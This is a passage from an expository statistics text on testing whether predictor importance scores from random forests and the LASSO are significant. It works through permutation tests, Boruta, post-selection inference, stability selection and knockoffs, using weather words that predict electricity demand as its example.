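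The p-value is the share of all scores, real and shuffled, that are at least as high as the real one. Altmann's version fits a distribution, such as the normal, to the shuffled scores, so it needs fewer shuffles.

The test also corrects for impurity importance's bias toward predictors with many possible splits. Suppose a common but useless word has an impurity importance of 8 and a rare but useful word has an importance of 5. If the common word also averages 8 when demand is shuffled, while the rare word averages 2, only the rare word is likely to pass the test.

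Degenhardt, Seifert and Szymczak (2017), in *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets*, tried a version of the test without the fitted curve on 5,000 predictors unrelated to the outcome. They selected a predictor only if its real score was higher than all 500 of its shuffled scores. An unrelated predictor has a 1 in 501 chance of passing, so about ten false selections would be expected. The median was ten. The error rate was right for each predictor, but an analyst who tests a whole vocabulary must still allow for the number of words.

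*Conditional variable importance for random forests* explains that shuffling the outcome tests the hypothesis that it is unrelated to all the predictors. A predictor that passes this test is probably associated with the outcome, directly or through other predictors. A predictor that fails may still be useful, because most splits in the real forest use strong predictors, so a weak one can score lower there than in the forests with shuffled outcomes.

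Shuffling single days makes the test far too lenient for time series, because it destroys the autocorrelation of demand. In the earlier example of two unrelated series with 100 observations, each keeping 90% of its value from one step to the next, chance correlations had a standard deviation of 0.31. Shuffling one of the series would reduce this to 0.10. A test that counts correlations beyond ±0.2 as significant would therefore pass about half of unrelated predictors instead of the intended 5%.

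A forecaster can instead pair each year's reports with another year's demand, which preserves both the autocorrelation and the season. This changes the hypothesis being tested. "January" would fail because it would do about as well with the wrong year's demand, and "snow" would pass only if it were related to demand beyond the usual seasonal pattern. The years must be interchangeable, so the forecaster has to remove any trend first.

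### Beating a shuffled copy

Boruta leaves the outcome unchanged and adds a shuffled copy of every predictor to the data. It then grows a random forest and compares each real predictor's importance score with the highest score among the copies. After several rounds, it keeps predictors that score significantly higher than the best copy and drops those that score significantly lower.

Degenhardt and colleagues found Boruta the most powerful of six methods. When 150 predictors were related to the outcome, Boruta found 79% of them, while recursive elimination, which looks for the smallest useful set, found 7%. With 5,000 useless predictors, Boruta selected four or five on average. Its rounds all use the same observations, so a predictor that happens to match the outcome in that sample can score well in every round, and adding rounds can't correct this.

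The 79% also depends on what counts as a correct selection. The team computed the outcome from three base variables and counted noisy copies of those variables as correct. This standard is sensible for a biologist who wants to find every gene connected with a disease, but wrong for a forecaster who wants to know what "snow" adds to "january".

If a predictor scores higher than its shuffled copy, that establishes only an association, because shuffling breaks the predictor's links with the other predictors as well as its link with demand. In the earlier example, demand depended only on cold and wind, and the word "bitter" had a correlation of 0.6 with each. "Bitter" has a covariance of 1.2 with demand, while its shuffled copy is unrelated to cold, wind and demand. We would therefore expect the real word to score much higher than the copy, although it adds nothing once cold and wind are known.

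Ordinary shuffled copies also lose the original's autocorrelation, so a word that marks a single unusual winter would have an unfair advantage over copies whose values are scattered across all ten years. Shuffling whole years at a time would be fairer.

### Testing what a predictor adds

Analysts can also compute a p-value for permutation importance by dividing the average rise in error by its standard error. Chamma and colleagues show why this goes wrong when predictors are correlated. Suppose the outcome equals $x_1$ plus noise, $x_2$ is irrelevant, both predictors have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A model trained on limited data might learn coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an avoidable squared error of 0.004. Shuffling $x_2$ raises this error to 0.020, so $x_2$ has an importance of 0.016. Collecting more test data doesn't reduce that importance, but it does shrink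 the standard error, so with enough data $x_2$ will be highly significant despite being irrelevant.

The test correctly indicates that the model uses $x_2$, which has a coefficient of 0.1, but it wrongly indicates that $x_2$ adds information about the outcome. Conditional permutation, which shuffles only the part of $x_2$ that $x_1$ doesn't predict, leaves the error at 0.004 and gives an importance of zero.

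Chamma and colleagues prove that their conditional test has the right error rate in large samples, provided both the model and the predictions of each predictor from the others are good enough. The theory assumes independent observations, but with daily demand, neighbouring days tend to have similar errors. The forecaster should therefore at least base the standard error on averages over long blocks of days.

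### Why ordinary p-values fail after a LASSO

An analyst might run a LASSO, refit the chosen predictors by least squares, and report the usual p-values. These are too small because their formula assumes that the analyst chose the predictors before seeing the data.

In the earlier example with 90 irrelevant, uncorrelated predictors, the penalty that gave the best forecasts kept any predictor whose estimate was more than 1.14 standard errors from zero, including about 23 of the 90. On average, 4.5 of the 90 have estimates more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual limit for a p-value of 0.05, and the model keeps all of these. So about 20% of the irrelevant predictors in the model look significant, instead of 5%.

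To correct a p-value here, we divide it by 0.254, the chance that an irrelevant predictor gets into the model at all:

| Estimate, in standard errors | Ordinary p-value | p-value allowing for selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.00006 | 0.0002 |

The correction matters most for predictors that barely entered the model. The ten relevant predictors in the example had estimates about ten standard errors from zero, so they would remain significant after the correction.

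Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, derived the correction for correlated predictors. They showed that the LASSO selects a given set of predictors and signs only when the outcomes satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Given that selection, each estimate follows a truncated normal distribution, whose truncation limits are used to calculate the interval. A 95% interval built this way contains its target at least 95% of the time among samples in which the LASSO selects those same predictors and signs.

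In data on diabetes, the LASSO kept body mass index, blood pressure and two blood measurements. One of the blood measurements was significant by the ordinary calculation, but not after correcting for the LASSO having chosen the predictors from the same data. For the strong predictors, the corrected confidence intervals were almost the same as the ordinary ones. Choosing the predictors on half the data and estimating their coefficients on the other half is also valid, but it made the intervals about 1.4 times as wide. In simulations with weak effects, some of the corrected intervals were very wide, especially for irrelevant predictors.

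Each interval estimates the predictor's coefficient in a least-squares model with only the selected predictors. At some penalties, the LASSO in the "bitter" example keeps only "bitter", which has a coefficient of 1.2 when it is the only predictor. A correct interval would then lie around 1.2 and exclude zero. The interval accounts for the LASSO having selected the predictors, but it doesn't correct a bad selection.

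According to the review in *More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso* (2018), the method assumes that the errors are normally distributed, that their variance is known or well estimated, and that the penalty is fixed in advance. Its basic formula allows correlated errors only if the analyst knows the correlations. For a long daily series, it may be simpler to choose the words using one set of years and estimate their coefficients using another, with standard errors that allow for autocorrelation.

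### The debiased LASSO

The debiased LASSO gives an interval for every predictor, including those with a coefficient of zero. It corrects the shrinkage by adding a term to each coefficient:

$$\hat b_j = \hat\beta_j + \frac{\text{Cov}(z_j, r)}{\text{Cov}(z_j, x_j)}$$

Here $r$ is the LASSO's residual, and $z_j$ is the part of predictor $j$ that the other predictors don't explain. When there are many predictors, a second LASSO estimates $z_j$.

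In the earlier example, "frost" had a correlation of 0.3 with demand and 0.7 with "freezing". With a $\lambda$ of 0.2, the LASSO gave "freezing" a coefficient of 0.4 and "frost" a coefficient of zero. The part of "frost" that "freezing" doesn't explain has a variance of 0.51 and a covariance of −0.12 with the LASSO's residual. The corrected coefficient for "frost" is −0.12/0.51, or −0.235, the same as the least-squares value.

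With 3,000 independent days, the 95% interval would run from about −0.27 to −0.20, so the analyst could say with some confidence that the coefficient is negative. This tests the coefficient's sign with "freezing" held constant.

The usual standard error is too small if both the residual and the unexplained part of "frost" are autocorrelated. If each kept 90% of its value from one day to the next, 3,000 days would give only as much information as about 315 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about −0.36 to −0.11. Adamek, Smeekes and Wilms extended the debiased LASSO to time series, with standard errors that allow for this dependence. Their theory covers large samples in which the dependence between observations fades as they get further apart in time.

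The debiased LASSO gives intervals for the coefficients in a model with all the predictors, unlike the method of Lee and colleagues. Lee and colleagues point out that this requires the linear model to be correct and most of its coefficients to be zero. Those assumptions are hard to defend for weather words. Tonini and colleagues note that research on inference after a LASSO has focused more on autocorrelated errors than on autocorrelated predictors.

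### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turn the idea of refitting a LASSO on different parts of the data into a procedure with an error bound:

1. Draw half of the observations at random, without replacement.
2. Run the LASSO over a range of penalties and record which predictors it selects at each one.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep every predictor that the LASSO selects in at least a share $\pi$ of the samples at some penalty.

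If $p$ is the number of predictors and $q$ is the average number that the LASSO selects per sample over the whole range of penalties, then

$$\text{expected number of false selections} \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

For the 1,202 British words, suppose the LASSO selects 30 words per sample and the analyst keeps those that appear in at least 90% of samples. The bound on the expected number of false selections is then $30^2/(0.8 \times 1202)$, or 0.94. If the LASSO selected 100 words per sample, the bound would be 10.4.

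The bound is useless if the analyst starts from the shortened list of 52 words. With 30 words selected per sample, the bound would be 21.6. The LASSO would have to select six or fewer words per sample to bring it below one. The bound also wouldn't account for the same data having been used to choose the 52 words.

The original proof of the bound assumed that the analyst had averaged over all possible halves of the data. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) shows that the bound holds for any number of pairs of samples, as long as the two samples in each pair don't overlap.

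Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of bacteria with measurements of 4,088 genes. They kept six genes that were associated with vitamin production and shuffled the measurements of the others among the samples, so that any link between those genes and the vitamin was due to chance. A LASSO with the penalty chosen by cross-validation included 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all among the six. But this was a fairly easy test, because shuffling also removed the correlations between the shuffled genes and those six.

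The proof of the bound requires the irrelevant predictors to be interchangeable, so that the LASSO is equally likely to select any of them. Words like "bitter" don't meet this requirement. If 20 irrelevant words followed the season closely enough for the LASSO to select them in nearly every sample, there would be 20 false selections, even with a calculated bound of 0.94.

A randomised version, which gives each predictor a random penalty in every sample, can help. Suppose that each of the three predictors in the "bitter" example has an even chance of having its penalty doubled. With plenty of data and a low overall penalty, the LASSO then excludes "bitter" whenever its own penalty is doubled, unless the penalties for cold and wind are doubled too. It selects "bitter" in 62.5% of samples, well below a threshold of 90%, and selects cold and wind in every sample. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove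 that this version can find the right predictors in large samples even if the irrepresentable condition fails, as long as the correlations are not too extreme.

Near-duplicates cause the opposite problem. If the LASSO picks "snow" in half of the samples and "freezing" in the other half, neither reaches 90%. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest also counting how often it picks at least one member of a group, which in this example is every time.

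The bound and its proof assume independent observations. If two slow-moving series correlate by chance over ten years, they will also correlate in a random half of the days, so the LASSO will keep selecting the predictor. Sampling five whole years out of ten gives 252 possible halves and would reveal words whose selection depends on one winter. The published bound doesn't cover sampling by year, and five years may be too few to find weaker predictors.

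### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are artificial copies of the predictors, generated without using the outcome. Swapping any predictor with its knockoff, unlike swapping it with a shuffled copy, would leave the correlations and other relationships among the predictors unchanged. A knockoff of "bitter" would still have a correlation of 0.6 with both cold and wind. Because "bitter" is related to demand only through those two, the real word would have no advantage over its knockoff in predicting demand.

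The analyst fits a LASSO or a forest to the predictors and their knockoffs together, then subtracts each knockoff's score (its absolute coefficient or permutation importance) from the original's. For a predictor that adds nothing, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative differences helps estimate how many of the large positive ones are false. If 30 words have differences above some cut-off and two have differences below the negative of that cut-off, the estimated share of false discoveries among the 30 is (2 + 1)/30, or 10%.

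If the analyst uses the lowest cut-off that keeps this estimate at or below 10%, the expected share of false discoveries is at most 10%. This guarantee applies to the list as a whole and gives no p-value for an individual word. The method also needs a fairly long list. With five selected words and no negative differences, the estimate is 1/5, which is above the 10% limit, so a forecaster with only five useful words would probably select none.

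The knockoff test's null hypothesis is that a predictor adds nothing once the others are known. This is much closer to how people usually read a chart than a hypothesis about association alone. But a predictor can't pass the test if the others determine its value. Every British report names its month, so a report that names none of the other eleven months must be from January. In a model with all twelve months, "January" and its knockoff would therefore be almost identical.

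The analyst must also know the joint distribution of the predictors, or estimate it well. Chamma and colleagues warn that even small errors in generating knockoffs can have large effects. In their analysis of Boston house values, Borgonovo and colleagues used two methods that should give the same importance score under the same assumption about the data. For the zoning variable in their regression model, conditional permutation gave 0.72 and knockoffs gave 54, so at least one was badly wrong. Generating realistic knockoffs would be even harder for 1,202 columns of mostly zeros.

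The standard knockoff guarantee assumes independent observations. Statisticians have extended knockoffs to time series by splitting the data into subsamples of widely spaced observations, running the method on each and combining the results. This works only if the gaps are long enough for the dependence to fade. A gap of a few weeks might be enough for daily weather, but a ten-year series contains only ten winters, whatever gap is used.

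### Planting known effects

A forecaster can also check whether a chart would reveal the true drivers of demand if they were known. For the weather reports, the test could work like this:

1. Keep the real reports in their real order.
2. Calculate an artificial demand series from chosen drivers, such as a fall of 1 GW per degree of the recorded temperature and 6 GW at weekends.
3. Add errors in whole-year blocks, taken from an ordinary model of real demand, so that they have realistic autocorrelation.
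4. Fit the forest and the LASSO exactly as before and draw the two charts.
5. Repeat with many different sets of errors.

In this artificial data, the month affects demand only through temperature. If "january" still came first in the chart, its high rank in the real chart would be no evidence that the month matters for any other reason. The forecaster could test the holiday explanation for "august" in the same way, by making one version of the data with a fall in demand during the August holidays and one without. If "august" ranked far above "july" only in the first version, the gap in the real chart would be better evidence for the explanation.

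In one of their simulations, Degenhardt and colleagues generated two groups of people using the correlations among 12,592 genes from breast cancer patients, and made 200 of the genes differ between the groups. None of the six methods ever selected the genes with the smallest differences. All except recursive elimination always selected the genes with the largest differences, which were six times as big. A gene's absence from a method's selection was therefore poor evidence that it had no effect.

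Simulations with planted effects also show whether an error comes from the model or from the importance score. In the ten-predictor simulation by Borgonovo and colleagues, conditional scores from a linear model and a neural network nearly matched the true values, while those from the random forest varied more.

Testing the chart on simulated data needs no theorem and can handle any model, error measure or pattern of dependence. But it shows only how the chart behaves under the conditions the forecaster chose to simulate. A chart that passes could still mislead if real demand depends on something the forecaster didn't think of.

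### A reliability score

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a general index of how stable an explanation is:

$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta}$$

ERI stands for Explanation Reliability Index, and $\Delta$ is the drift, the average change in the scores after a small change in conditions. Drift is measured after adding noise to the inputs, adding and merging redundant predictors, moving to the next time step, and retraining the model. A perfectly stable explanation has an ERI of 1.

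They tested several explanation methods on neural networks, including one that forecasts hourly electricity demand in five Norwegian zones. The table shows the drift for some of these methods. Integrated gradients adds up how strongly the forecast responds to an input as the input moves from zero to its actual value.

| Explanation | Added noise | Redundant predictors | Next time step | Retraining |
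|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Permutation importance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Random numbers | 6.36 | 5.65 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

Permutation importance had an index of about 0.5 on every measure, so it was not very stable in this test. But random numbers drifted less than any of the three real methods after a time step or retraining. Low drift on these measures therefore can't show that an explanation contains any information.

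Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They point out that a useless constant explanation gets a perfect index, and they call reliability necessary but not sufficient. They also report that explanations with a high index picked more useful predictors. On the Norwegian data, a linear model using the top predictors from integrated gradients had an $R^2$ of 0.72, compared with 0.33 for permutation importance. But the two methods had almost the same drift on those data, so the index can't explain the difference.

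The index adds little to the two charts of weather words. A LASSO has the same coefficients every day, so its chart doesn't change with noise in the inputs or from one day to the next. Refitting the LASSO to the same data also gives the same result, and its errors in the electricity study were identical in all ten runs. The chart would get a perfect index on three of the four measures even if its coefficients had the wrong signs. The test with redundant predictors is more useful because it would show how the LASSO divides a coefficient between near-duplicates such as "snow" and "freezing".

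### Matching the test to the claim

The table lists the claims these tests can support. None of the tests can show that a predictor causes the outcome, because that requires the kind of evidence natural experiments provide.

| Claim | Test that bears on it | What remains open after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the predictor | For a forest, ordinary permutation importance on later data, with a standard error based on long blocks; for a LASSO, a non-zero coefficient is enough | Whether another good model would need it |
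| The predictor is associated with the outcome | Shuffled outcomes or Boruta, shuffling whole years | Whether it adds anything to the other predictors |
| The predictor adds information | Conditional permutation, dropping it and refitting, knockoffs, or the debiased LASSO | Whether it would still add information if the model had other predictors |
| The LASSO would select the predictor again | Stability selection, sampling whole years | Whether it only stands in for relevant predictors, as "bitter" does |
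| The sign of the coefficient is right, given the other predictors | An interval from the debiased LASSO, or a selection-adjusted interval if the comparison is only with the other selected predictors | Which way the outcome would move if someone changed the predictor |
| The chart can pick out the true drivers | Planted effects | Whether real demand works like the simulation |
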